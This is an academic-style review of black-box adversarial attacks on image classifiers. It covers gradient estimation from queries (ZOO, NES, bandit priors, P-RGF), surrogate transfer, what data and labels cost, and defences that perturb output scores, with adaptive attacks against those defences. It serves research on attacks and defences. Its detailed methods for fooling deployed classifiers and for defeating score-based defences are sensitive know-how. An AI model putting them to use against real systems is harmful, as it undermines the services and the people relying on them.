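# Gradient estimation in black-box adversarial attacks and the data that surrogate models need

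## How a classifier can be attacked through its output scores

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a black-box attack, the attacker makes such an input without access to the model's internals and can only send it images and read its outputs. Researchers have studied these attacks since the mid-2010s, mainly on image classifiers. Much of their work deals with the model's gradient, which gives the most effective small change to an image but which an outsider cannot compute. An attacker can make up for the lack of a gradient with repeated queries to the model, with other models, or with collections of images, and published methods differ widely in how much of each they need.

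### Scores, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns a score for each class it has learned. The scores may be logits, which are the raw outputs of the last layer, or probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits so that they are positive and add up to 1. The model's prediction is the class with the highest score. If a model returns only the name of that class, its output is called a hard label.

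The attacker first needs a single number for how close the model is to a mistake. This number is the loss. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, use a margin:

margin = score of the true class − highest score of any other class

An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, falls below zero, since any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and lowers the highest score of any other class minus the score of the chosen one. Many papers describe attacks that instead raise the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability.

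An attacker can calculate the loss from the scores, but calculating its gradient with respect to the input directly requires the model's weights. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel changes.

A perturbation limit, usually written ε, caps how far the attacker may move from the original image. Under the ℓ2 norm the size of a change is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Under the ℓ∞ (l-infinity) norm it is the largest change to any single pixel. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, describe the standard way to work within such a limit, projected gradient descent. For a margin that the attacker wants to lower, one step is

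x_next = Π(x − η·g)

where x is the current image and η the step size. For an ℓ2 limit, g is the gradient divided by its length; for an ℓ∞ limit, it is the sign of each entry. The projection Π moves an image that has gone past the limit back to the nearest permitted one.

Suppose a classifier takes a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂) and computes a cat logit of 3x₁ + 0.5 and a dog logit of 4x₂. On the image (0.6, 0.5) the logits are 2.3 and 2.0, so it predicts cat with a probability of 57%. The margin, which is the cat logit minus the dog logit, is 0.3. Its gradient is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the margin falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A step of size 0.2 in that direction leads to (0.48, 0.66). If the ℓ2 limit is 0.1, this step is twice as long as allowed, and projection moves the image back to (0.54, 0.58). The logits there are 2.12 and 2.32, so the margin is −0.2 and the prediction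 changes to dog. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the attacker would instead shift each pixel by 0.05 against the sign of its gradient entry. This gives (0.55, 0.55), where the prediction is also dog, with a margin of −0.05.

A step of the same length in another direction may not lower the margin at all. From the original image, a step of 0.1 at right angles to the gradient ends at (0.68, 0.56), where the margin is still 0.3. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how well a guessed direction matches the gradient. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In this toy classifier, a step of 0.1 along a guess with cosine similarity c lowers the margin by 0.5c, so any guess with c above 0.6 flips the prediction, and the attacker needs only a rough estimate of the gradient. Even a rough estimate is harder to find on real images because they contain many more numbers.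 Cheng and colleagues put the input size on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, at about 270,000 numbers.

### What the attacker can see

The calculation above used the weights 3 and 4. An attacker who can read them works in the white-box setting, which the US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines as full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model under attack, called the target model, and can at most query it. In each query, the attacker sends the target one input and receives its answer.

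In a score-based attack the target returns its scores, while in a hard-label attack (often called decision-based) it returns only the predicted class. In the toy example, a step of 0.01 lowers the margin from 0.3 to 0.25. An attacker who sees scores notices this at once, but the hard label stays "cat" until the image crosses the boundary. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, puts strong score-based attacks at dozens of queries per example and hard-label ones at thousands. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2023 survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues, compares attacks at a fixed limit of 10,000 queries. The best hard-label attack had a success rate of 20%, meaning that the target misclassified that share of the attacked images within the query and perturbation limits. With full scores, the rate was close to 100%.

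*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) describes the score-based threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may do, in much the same way as the earlier papers. The attacker can make up to a fixed number of queries, choosing each one based on the previous answers, and receives a vector of probabilities each time. This basic setting assumes that the target returns its scores unaltered. The paper proposes a defence that leaves the top class unchanged but shifts the scores so that the gradient an attacker reconstructs from them points the wrong way.

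NIST also has a gray-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as one who has data distributed identically to the target's training data. Most attack papers instead use "black-box" to mean only that the weights are hidden, so the attacker may still have much of what was used to build the target.

### Two substitutes for the gradient

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradient can instead use the gradient of a surrogate, a model the attacker has full access to. The attacker uses this gradient to make an adversarial example for the surrogate, which may also fool the target. The tendency of adversarial examples to fool other models is called transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the pure form of the attack as one that sends the target no queries while making the example. The usual explanation for transfer is that models that learn the same task tend to learn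 similar boundaries between classes.

The other way is to estimate the gradient from queries, by changing the image slightly and recording how the score moves.

The weakness of transfer, as Cheng and colleagues explain, is that nothing corrects the attacker when the surrogate's gradient leads to a region where the target is not fooled. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) reports that in ImageNet experiments, targeted examples made on the best single surrogate fooled the target 0.2% of the time, and those made on several surrogates together 3.4%. Transfer methods have improved greatly since. In tests by Suya, Suri and colleagues, one targeted attack reached nearly 80% on a standard ImageNet network when run long enough, though success could fall below 60% when they halved the perturbation limit. An attacker who watches only the surrogate also cannot reliably tell when to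 stop. In the same tests, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. Against a target hardened by training on adversarial examples, success on the target peaked after about ten iterations.

Querying the target gives an attacker direct information about it, but each query takes time, may cost money, and adds to the risk of detection. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) estimated that an attacker might need tens of thousands of queries for each adversarial example.

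Attackers can therefore combine the two methods, using a surrogate to make a guess and queries to check and correct it. Suya, Chi and colleagues started a query attack from examples that had failed to transfer. On ImageNet the success rate rose from 3.4% to nearly 100%. On two smaller benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the mean number of queries fell by more than 75% for normally trained targets. In the survey, a similar scheme with four surrogates reduced the average for the Square Attack, a query method based on random search, from 2,317 queries to 117, and every attack still succeeded. That average includes images that transfer without any search, so the saving may be much smaller for an image that is hard to attack.

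A surrogate can also suggest directions for the queries to test, in which case it serves as a reference model. In 2019, Suya, Chi and colleagues found that the gradients of their surrogates and targets were almost perpendicular, and concluded that simply mixing the two was not feasible. The same year, however, Cheng and colleagues based their whole attack on the surrogate's gradient, with a rule for how heavily to rely on it.

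### What else the attacker may hold

Any attack that uses a surrogate model needs a way to get one. Suya, Suri and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by their assumptions along four axes.

| Axis | Levels, from least to most favourable to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Query access | No queries before the final input; interactive queries |
| Detail of the answers | Hard label; scores of the top few classes; scores of all classes |
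| Quality of auxiliary data | No overlap with the target's training distribution; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | Too little to train a useful model; enough to train one |

Auxiliary data are images, labeled or unlabeled, that the attacker holds besides the one under attack. Their quality depends on how much their images and classes overlap with those in the target model's training set. If both overlap completely, the data are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training set. "Enough" data is only roughly defined, but the survey suggests using the amount needed to train a surrogate whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the target's.

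Pretrained models, which anyone can download, don't fit neatly into this grid, and the survey treats them as an additional resource. It counts an attacker who uses one as having no initial data, but rates quality by the model's training data. Using a pretrained ImageNet classifier to attack another ImageNet classifier therefore counts as complete overlap, even if the attacker has no images.

Several cells of the grid are empty. The survey found no attack that assumes plenty of data from a different source than the target's, although it considers this the most realistic case. It found only one attack designed for a target that returns the scores of its top few classes.

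*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) criticizes transfer research on related grounds, because in nearly all the methods it tabulates, the surrogate and target were trained on the same dataset and the same classes. Jalwana and colleagues trained surrogates on images collected from the web and used them to attack ImageNet models. With four surrogates, the target's accuracy fell by 58% to 61%, compared with 72% when the surrogates were ImageNet models of the same four architectures. The web-trained surrogates covered at most 25 classes and the ImageNet surrogates covered all 1,000, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the images and how much from the classes.

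### What labels and queries cost

The survey's axes do not separate labelled images from unlabelled ones, though their prices can differ considerably. A label names an image's class, and an attacker can get one from a person, a public dataset, or the target.

AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* page lists payments to crowd workers of $0.012 to $1.20 per image classification task. Workers make mistakes, and AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* page recommends several reviewers per item, each paid separately. At the lowest rate, three workers cost 3.6 cents per image, or $360 for 10,000 images, before any platform fees.

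A public dataset is already labeled, but it helps the attacker only if its classes match the target's closely enough. The attacker can instead collect images by searching the web for class names, which takes little effort but gives noisy data. Jalwana and colleagues checked such a collection by eye and discarded about a quarter of it.

The third source of training data for a surrogate is the target itself. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) showed that an attacker could send the target unlabelled images and train a surrogate on its answers, instead of labelling a training set independently. These answers can be inexpensive. For example, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists the first 1,000 label requests each month as free and further requests, up to five million, at $1.50 per 1,000, so 10,000 requests in a month cost $13.50. The target's answers may be wrong,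 but a surrogate meant to imitate the target needs to learn its mistakes too.

An attacker makes the queries for training a surrogate only once, but searching for adversarial examples takes new queries for every image attacked. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* (2018) describes the number of queries needed to train a surrogate as usually huge. It reports cutting that number by more than 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 while keeping agreement, the share of inputs on which surrogate and target predict the same class, above 85%. Methods that start without any data can need far more queries. Suya, Suri and colleagues cite DisGUIDE, which needs at least four million on CIFAR-10.

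If training a surrogate takes T queries and each attack then takes q₁, attacking N images takes T + N·q₁ queries. If each attack would take q₀ queries without the surrogate, training it reduces the total only when N exceeds T/(q₀ − q₁). Suppose a surrogate that took four million queries to train saved 2,200 per image, as the survey's four surrogates did. The attacker would need to attack about 1,800 images before the savings matched the queries used in training. The two figures come from different experiments, so this gives only the order of magnitude, but for someone with a handful of images, training would take far more queries than it saved.

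A pretrained surrogate has T = 0 and saves queries from the first image on which it helps. The same is true of a surrogate that the attacker trains on labels from people, but the attacker must pay for those labels. At the prices above, one label from three workers costs as much as 24 queries. Human labelling does have the advantage of not appearing in the target's logs.

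## Estimating the gradient from queries alone

An attacker with no surrogate model and no auxiliary data can still estimate the target's gradient from small differences in its scores. The best-known attacks of this kind date from 2017 and 2018. Their query counts are the baseline for judging how much extra data helps.

### One pixel value at a time

The simplest estimate is a finite difference. The attacker changes one pixel value by a small amount h and divides the resulting change in the loss by h. In the two-pixel classifier above, whose margin is 3x₁ + 0.5 − 4x₂, raising the first pixel from 0.6 to 0.61 raises the margin from 0.3 to 0.33. Dividing 0.03 by 0.01 gives 3, which is the first entry of the gradient.

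Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, short for "zeroth order optimization", used the symmetric version of this estimate:

g_i ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here f is the loss and e_i is the direction that changes only pixel value i. The error shrinks with the square of h, but each entry takes two queries. A one-sided difference takes one query per entry, plus one for the unchanged image.

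A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so the number of inputs, D, is 150,528. Estimating one full gradient then takes 301,056 queries with symmetric differences or 150,529 with one-sided ones, and an attack may take hundreds of steps, each of which needs a new gradient.

ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient in each iteration. It picks 128 pixel values, estimates their gradient entries with 256 queries, and updates only those values. Its loss compares the logarithms of the probabilities, because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class, and the logarithm keeps that class from dominating the others. The attack minimises the squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation plus the weighted loss, so it keeps shrinking the perturbation after its first success. It sets no fixed limit on the perturbation.

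All of ZOO's untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 succeeded, as did 98.9% of its targeted attacks on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. Its untargeted perturbations on CIFAR-10 were only about 11% larger than those of the white-box attack it imitates. Chen and colleagues report running times for these tests instead of query counts.

ImageNet required a smaller search space, so the attack optimised a 32 × 32 pattern with three colour channels (3,072 values) and enlarged it to the full size of the image. With at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, it fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images. The perturbations were about three times as long as the white-box ones.

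Chen and colleagues also tried one deliberately hard targeted attack, making the classifier label an image of a bagel as a grand piano. They enlarged the pattern in stages to 128 × 128 and sampled more often from the regions that had changed most. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the staged enlargement, it had still not succeeded after 20,000 iterations.

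### Random directions

The attacker can instead change all pixel values at once. In the random gradient-free (RGF) method, which Cheng and colleagues take as their starting point, the attacker draws q random directions u₁ to u_q, each of length 1, and measures the slope of the loss along each one. The estimate is the average of the directions, each multiplied by its slope:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [(f(x + σu_i) − f(x)) / σ] · u_i

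The small number σ is the size of the test step. The method takes q + 1 queries because all q differences use the same score for the unchanged image.

Suppose the attacker of the two-pixel classifier draws the direction (0.6, 0.8). The margin's slope along it is 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −1.4, and multiplying the direction by this slope gives (−0.84, −1.12). The cosine similarity of this estimate with the true gradient (3, −4) is 0.28. The original direction pointed away from the gradient, but multiplying it by its negative slope reversed it. So if the test step is small enough, no draw can contribute a term that points away from the gradient.

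With many dimensions, however, each term points only very slightly towards it. The expected accuracy follows from three averages, where ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient and all directions are equally likely:

- The inner product of the estimate with the gradient averages ‖g‖²/D.
- The squared length of a single term also averages ‖g‖²/D, so the q terms together contribute ‖g‖²/(qD) to the squared length of the estimate.
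- The products of different terms contribute a further (1 − 1/q)·‖g‖²/D².

If the attacker rescales the estimate to its best length, the share of the gradient's squared length that it captures is the square of the first average, divided by ‖g‖² times the sum of the other two. This simplifies to

share = q / (D + q − 1)

which is also what the general theorem of Cheng and colleagues gives when no direction is more likely than another. The square root of the share is roughly the cosine similarity to expect. For D = 150,528 the figures are:

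| Random directions q | Share of squared length | Approximate cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000066 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.00033 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.0066 | 0.081 |
| 10,000 | 0.062 | 0.25 |
| 150,528 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Random directions are no more informative than single pixel values. Fifty one-sided differences on randomly chosen pixel values also capture an expected 50/D, or 0.00033, of the gradient's squared length. With as many differences as pixel values, the pixel-by-pixel method recovers the whole gradient, while random directions recover half of its squared length because they partly overlap.

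### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, arrived at nearly the same estimator by another route. Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. Instead of the loss at the image itself, it considers the average loss over a cloud of images made by adding Gaussian noise. The gradient of this average needs only loss values:

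gradient of average loss = (1/σ) · average of f(x + σu) · u

The attack draws its noise in opposite pairs, u and −u, a technique called antithetic sampling. With n pairs the estimate is

ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ [f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i)] · u_i

Pairing makes the estimate less noisy by removing the part of the loss that is the same on both sides of the image. But it uses two queries per direction, so for the same number of queries NES tests about half as many directions as RGF and captures about half the share. After each estimate, the attack takes an ordinary projected gradient step under an ℓ∞ limit.

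The paper tests NES with a targeted attack on Inception-v3, using 1,000 ImageNet images, randomly chosen target classes and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, under a cap of one million. The paper reports that this is two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO needed. Part of that gap arises because ZOO also minimizes the perturbation, while NES stops at the first success within the limit.

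Ilyas and colleagues adapted the attack to models that return less information. With only the name and score of the top class, it succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. With hard labels alone, it succeeded on 90% of 100 images with a median of 2.7 million queries. Unlike the basic attack, both versions need one image of the target class to start from, which they gradually move towards the original image.

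### Why such poor estimates are enough

An attack can succeed with an inaccurate estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested this by taking a single step on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, shifting every pixel value up or down by 0.05. They used the correct gradient sign for a randomly chosen fraction of the values and random signs for the rest. When that fraction was 20%, the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

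This shows that an attack tolerates large errors, but the errors of NES and RGF are much larger. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct in this test. An estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.018 has only about 50.6% of the signs correct, if the entries of both the gradient and the estimate are roughly normally distributed.

The number of pixels explains the rest. Shifting 150,528 values by 0.05 each changes the image by a distance of 0.05 × √150,528 = 19.4. Using only the signs of the estimate lowers its cosine similarity from 0.018 to about 0.0145, again assuming normally distributed entries, so the image moves about 0.28 in the direction of the gradient. In the ImageNet tests of Chen and colleagues, the white-box attack needed an average change of 0.37 to fool Inception-v3. A single step based on 50 random directions therefore moves the image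 a distance of the same order along the gradient. This also holds for larger images, because the step length grows as √D while the cosine similarity falls as 1/√D. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the loss has a constant slope over the whole step and ignores any effect of the random part.

It also explains why random directions work better than single pixel values under an ℓ∞ limit, even though both capture the same share of the gradient. After 50 single-pixel differences, the attacker knows the signs of only 50 values and can shift only those, so the useful distance is about 0.005 instead of 0.28.

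Attacks also take many steps, and the errors of successive estimates partly cancel because they are independent. Their components along the true gradient add up as long as the gradient stays about the same. Under that condition, 200 steps with 50 directions each are together as accurate as one estimate with 10,000 directions, which has a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the true gradient.

### The limit without prior knowledge

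Ilyas and colleagues argue in the same paper that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. Each finite difference gives the slope in one direction. After k of them, the attacker has only k linear equations for D unknown entries, so infinitely many gradients fit. The least-squares method chooses the shortest of these, which is the projection of the true gradient onto the space that the k directions span. They cite a proof that this estimate has the smallest error among those that fit the measurements exactly. NES adds up the directions multiplied by their slopes, which gives almost the same answer because random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

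The paper's theorem on this point bounds the difference between the two methods' inner products with the gradient. For 300,000 inputs and 100 queries, the bound is 1.25 times ‖g‖², but the least-squares inner product averages only 100/300,000 of ‖g‖². The bound is therefore too loose to show how close the methods are at this size. The share formula gives better support. With k queries and D inputs, least squares captures an average share of k/D and random directions capture k/(D + k − 1), a relative difference of 0.03% for these numbers.

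If the gradient were sparse, meaning that a few large components made up most of it, methods from compressed sensing could recover it from fewer measurements. The researchers looked for sparsity in the gradients of 5,000 images, using pixel values and two other standard ways to decompose an image, and found none that would help.

### Priors from the image and the previous step

To do better, the attacker must know something about the gradient beforehand. *Prior Convictions* identifies two such priors, neither of which requires auxiliary data.

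The first is the previous gradient. The true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but NES makes each new estimate without using the last one.

The second is the structure of images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and similar gradient entries. The researchers averaged the gradient over square tiles and found that the result still pointed largely in the original direction, so an attacker can estimate one value per tile and colour channel. The experiments used tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, which reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of 36, to about 4,200 for a 224 × 224 image. With 50 random directions, the estimate then has a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the tiled gradient, compared with 0.018 without tiling. Some of this sixfold gain is lost because the tiled gradient only approximates the true one.

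The attack combines both priors in a scheme from bandit optimisation, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the loss of that action. It keeps a running guess v of the gradient, with one entry per tile if it uses the second prior. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Query the target at two points, reached from the current image by small steps along v + δu and v − δu, where δ sets how far the two differ.
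3. Shift v towards u if the first point has the higher loss (for a loss that the attacker wants to raise), and away from u otherwise, in proportion to the difference.
4. Move the image a short way along v and keep v for the next round.

The attack thus updates the image after every two queries, and v accumulates information from all earlier queries. The researchers compared this attack with NES in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 ImageNet images and at most 10,000 queries per image.

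| Attack | Norm | Mean queries per success | Failures | Mean queries on images that NES also fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | ℓ∞ | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandit, previous gradient only | ℓ∞ | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Bandit, both priors | ℓ∞ | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| NES | ℓ2 | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, previous gradient only | ℓ2 | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandit, both priors | ℓ2 | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

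The mean query count over successful attacks can mislead, because a method that also succeeds on harder images includes their higher counts. Under the ℓ∞ limit, using only the previous gradient as a prior halved the failures but raised the mean slightly. On the images where NES also succeeded, the mean fell by 30%. With both priors, it fell by about 60% under the ℓ∞ limit and by two thirds under the ℓ2 limit.

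However, the bandit attack failed more often than NES against VGG16, an older network. Under the ℓ2 limit, it failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. The researchers had tuned the settings for Inception-v3 and kept them for the other networks.

Later tests suggest that attacks without surrogate data now need even fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* includes attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. NES averaged 1,406 queries per success, the bandit attack 428 and the Square Attack 74, and each fooled the network on more than 99% of the images. The Square Attack tries square patches at random and keeps those that lower the margin, without estimating a gradient. A surrogate that improves on NES may therefore still do worse than the best attack that uses queries alone. However, these averages are comparable only within one experiment,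 and the survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues found a far higher average for the Square Attack.

The bandit framework accepts any prior that can supply a likely direction, such as a surrogate's gradient.

### Defences that alter the scores

Finite differences magnify small errors in the scores because the attacker divides by a small step. In the two-pixel example, where the step was 0.01, an error of 0.05 in one of the two margins changes the estimated slope by 5, which is more than the true slope of 3. Three defences published in 2026 exploit this weakness. Each alters the scores after the model has computed them but leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the model's accuracy on ordinary images stays the same.

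*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all logits by a new positive random number for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, but the gaps between their logits change. If the factor is 2 for the unchanged two-pixel image and 1 for the altered one, the attacker sees margins of 0.6 and 0.33 and calculates a slope of −27 instead of 3.

With factors between 0.5 and 10, the success rate against the ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 99% to 58% for NES, from nearly 100% to 54% for the bandit attack, and from 100% to 60% for the Square Attack. With factors of up to 1,000, the rate was 57% for NES but 28% for the bandit attack. The bandit attack's rate probably fell further because it acts on two queries at a time, while NES averaged 60 samples before each step in these tests.

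Users of the model receive less reliable confidence scores. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range of factors and to 4.5% with the wider one. This matters in applications that act only on confident predictions or use the gap between the top two classes to detect unfamiliar inputs.

For each query, Javeri and colleagues' defence calculates how the model's logits respond to changes in the image. It then searches for altered probabilities that make the apparent loss gradient point as far as possible from the true one, while limiting the total change so that the reported probabilities stay close to the originals. The defence uses no randomness, so repeating the queries does not correct the attacker's estimate.

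The tests allowed 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, the bandit attack's success rate fell from 98% to 28% under an ℓ∞ limit and from 83% to 1% under an ℓ2 limit. On ImageNet, its success rate against a ResNet-50 under an ℓ∞ limit fell from 87% to 36%.

The measured angles explain only part of this effect. In attacks on ten ImageNet images, the reported angles between the apparent and true gradients ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. All are below 90°, so the apparent gradient still points partly in the right direction. At 50°, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is 0.64, and an attacker could compensate by using about 2.4 times as many random directions. But the paper's theoretical argument relies on gradients that point in opposing directions. Something else must contribute to the large drop in success, perhaps abrupt changes in the altered scores from one query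 to the next.

This defence changes the scores more than the others in the same comparison. On average, the absolute changes to an image's probabilities added up to 0.58 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling. The defence also adds about 15% to the time per prediction and requires access to the model's gradients, which the model's operator normally has.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, alter only the margin between the top two classes. They divide the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ, and each interval into narrow bands. Bands alternate between two formulas, where m is the true margin, b the start of its interval and h a constant between 0 and 1:

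upper = b + hτ + (1 − h)(m − b)

lower = b + hτ − h(m − b)

As the true margin shrinks, the reported margin shrinks on an upper band and grows on a lower band. With the paper's settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, true margins of 2.95, 2.85 and 2.80 become 3.865, 0.945 and 0.960. The attacker sees a large improvement and then a slight setback, although both steps brought the image closer to misclassification. A finite difference within a lower band has the wrong sign, and one that crosses between bands is far too large. A search that keeps only apparent improvements tends to get stuck on a lower band, because further progress within the same interval raises the reported margin.

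The evidence for this defence comes only from the Square Attack. Fu and colleagues found other attacks, including the bandit attack, too weak in preliminary tests to give meaningful results, so the defence's effect on gradient estimators is inferred from its construction rather than measured. With 2,500 queries per image, the Square Attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended WideResNet-50 to 1.6% on images the network originally classified correctly. With the defence, accuracy was 72.3%.

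The method needs no access to the model's weights and hardly any computation, but it can distort confidence considerably. The reported margin may differ from the true one by up to τ. When the margin is measured in logits, a shift of 6 changes the odds between the top two classes by a factor of about 400.

### Attacks that allow for the defence

Results against standard attacks overstate a defence's protection if attackers know about the defence and adapt to it. Attackers can weaken defences that rely on random changes by repeating each query and averaging the answers. When the attacker sent each input 100 times, the Square Attack's success rate against random logit scaling on CIFAR-10 rose from about 40% with single queries to 74%. Averaging multiplies the number of queries needed for every step, which makes the attack slower and easier to detect.

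Averaging does not help against fixed changes, but an attacker may be able to exploit their pattern. Two of the three papers show this for AAA, a 2022 defence that bends the reported loss into a wave. An attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress gets past much of that protection. In tests by Fu and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of an AAA-protected network from 61.7% to 41.5%.

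The newer defences held up better, but the adaptive attacks used to test them were weak. The most damaging adaptive attack on the dashed-line method, which sometimes accepts steps that appear to hinder the attack, lowered the accuracy of the protected WideResNet-50 from 72.3% to 60.9%. It left an undefended network at 58.1%, compared with 1.6% for the standard version, so the adaptation had removed most of the attack's strength. Javeri and colleagues tested their defence on a vision transformer with two adaptive attacks, which succeeded on 24% and 30% of images, compared with 34% for the unmodified Square Attack. Neither paper therefore establishes how its defence would fare against a strong attack designed for it.

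None of the three defences affects an attack that ignores the scores. Hard-label attackers receive the same answers as before, as do attackers who train a surrogate on the target's predicted classes.

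## One fully trained surrogate as a guide: the P-RGF attack

The prior-guided random gradient-free method (P-RGF), a 2019 attack by Cheng and colleagues, works like RGF but biases the random test directions towards a surrogate's gradient. It sets the strength of this bias by estimating, as it runs, how closely the surrogate's gradient agrees with the target model's.

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2019) had already biased a random search towards a surrogate's gradient, in an attack on models that return only hard labels. It set the strength of the bias in advance, whereas P-RGF calculates it from a formula. Despite this difference, a reviewer of P-RGF for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, gave the lack of novelty as their main concern.

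### Directions tilted towards the surrogate

Let v be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1. P-RGF draws each test direction as

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

where r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. The direction u then also has length 1, and λ is the share of its squared length that lies along v. With λ = 1, every test direction is v itself. With λ = 0, the attacker tests only directions perpendicular to v, and λ = 1/D corresponds to ordinary RGF. The rest is the same as in RGF.

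To find the best λ, Cheng and colleagues define the error of an estimate ĝ of the true gradient g as

L(ĝ) = min over b ≥ 0 of E‖g − bĝ‖²

where E stands for the average over the random draws. The factor b rescales the estimate to its best length, because the attack uses only its direction. Multiplying out the square and choosing the best b gives

L(ĝ) = ‖g‖² − (g·E[ĝ])² / E‖ĝ‖²

Both averages depend on the test directions only through the matrix C = E[uuᵀ], which records how strongly the directions favour each part of the input space. If the test step is very small, each of the q terms in the estimate equals (u·g)u. Its average is Cg, and its squared length averages gᵀCg because u has length 1. Combining q independent terms gives the paper's Theorem 1:

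L(ĝ) = ‖g‖² − (gᵀCg)² / [(1 − 1/q)·gᵀC²g + (1/q)·gᵀCg]

When all directions are equally likely, C is the identity matrix divided by D, and the theorem reduces to the share formula for RGF. For P-RGF it is

C = λ·vvᵀ + [(1 − λ)/(D − 1)]·(I − vvᵀ)

The error then depends on the surrogate only through α, the cosine similarity between v and g. Minimising it over λ gives an optimal value, λ*, in three regimes:

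| Squared cosine similarity α² | Optimal weight λ* |
|---|---|
| At most 1/(D + 2q − 2) | 0 |
| Between the two limits | (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1) |
| At least (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2) | 1 |

Below the lower limit, the surrogate's gradient is less informative than a random direction, so the attack searches in other directions. Above the upper limit, the attack skips the q queries and uses v as the estimate. Between the limits, λ* rises with α. For any surrogate that is better than a random direction, λ* falls as q grows, because the attack needs the surrogate less when it has more queries.

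The theorem covers a single estimate, not a complete attack. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) analyses how fast methods such as P-RGF approach an optimum, but leaves non-convex functions to future work. A neural network's loss is non-convex (it can have many separate peaks and valleys), so the analysis gives no guarantee for attacks on neural networks.

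### What a surrogate is worth in queries

For a 224 × 224 colour image, D is 150,528. With q = 50, the two limits correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.0026 and 0.026. The table shows Theorem 1's predictions for surrogates of different quality. For comparison, 50 random directions alone give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.018.

| Surrogate's cosine similarity α | λ* | Estimate's cosine similarity with λ* | With λ fixed at 0.5 |
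|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 0.025 | 0.17 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.100 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

The optimal weight stays low over most of the middle range and then climbs steeply to 1. Mixing also gains little in that range. At α = 0.02, it raises the cosine similarity only from 0.020 to 0.022. Most of the formula's benefit therefore comes from determining when to use the surrogate alone and when to nearly ignore it.

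Setting α² equal to the share that q random directions capture gives the value of a surrogate in queries:

q = α²(D − 1) / (1 − α²)

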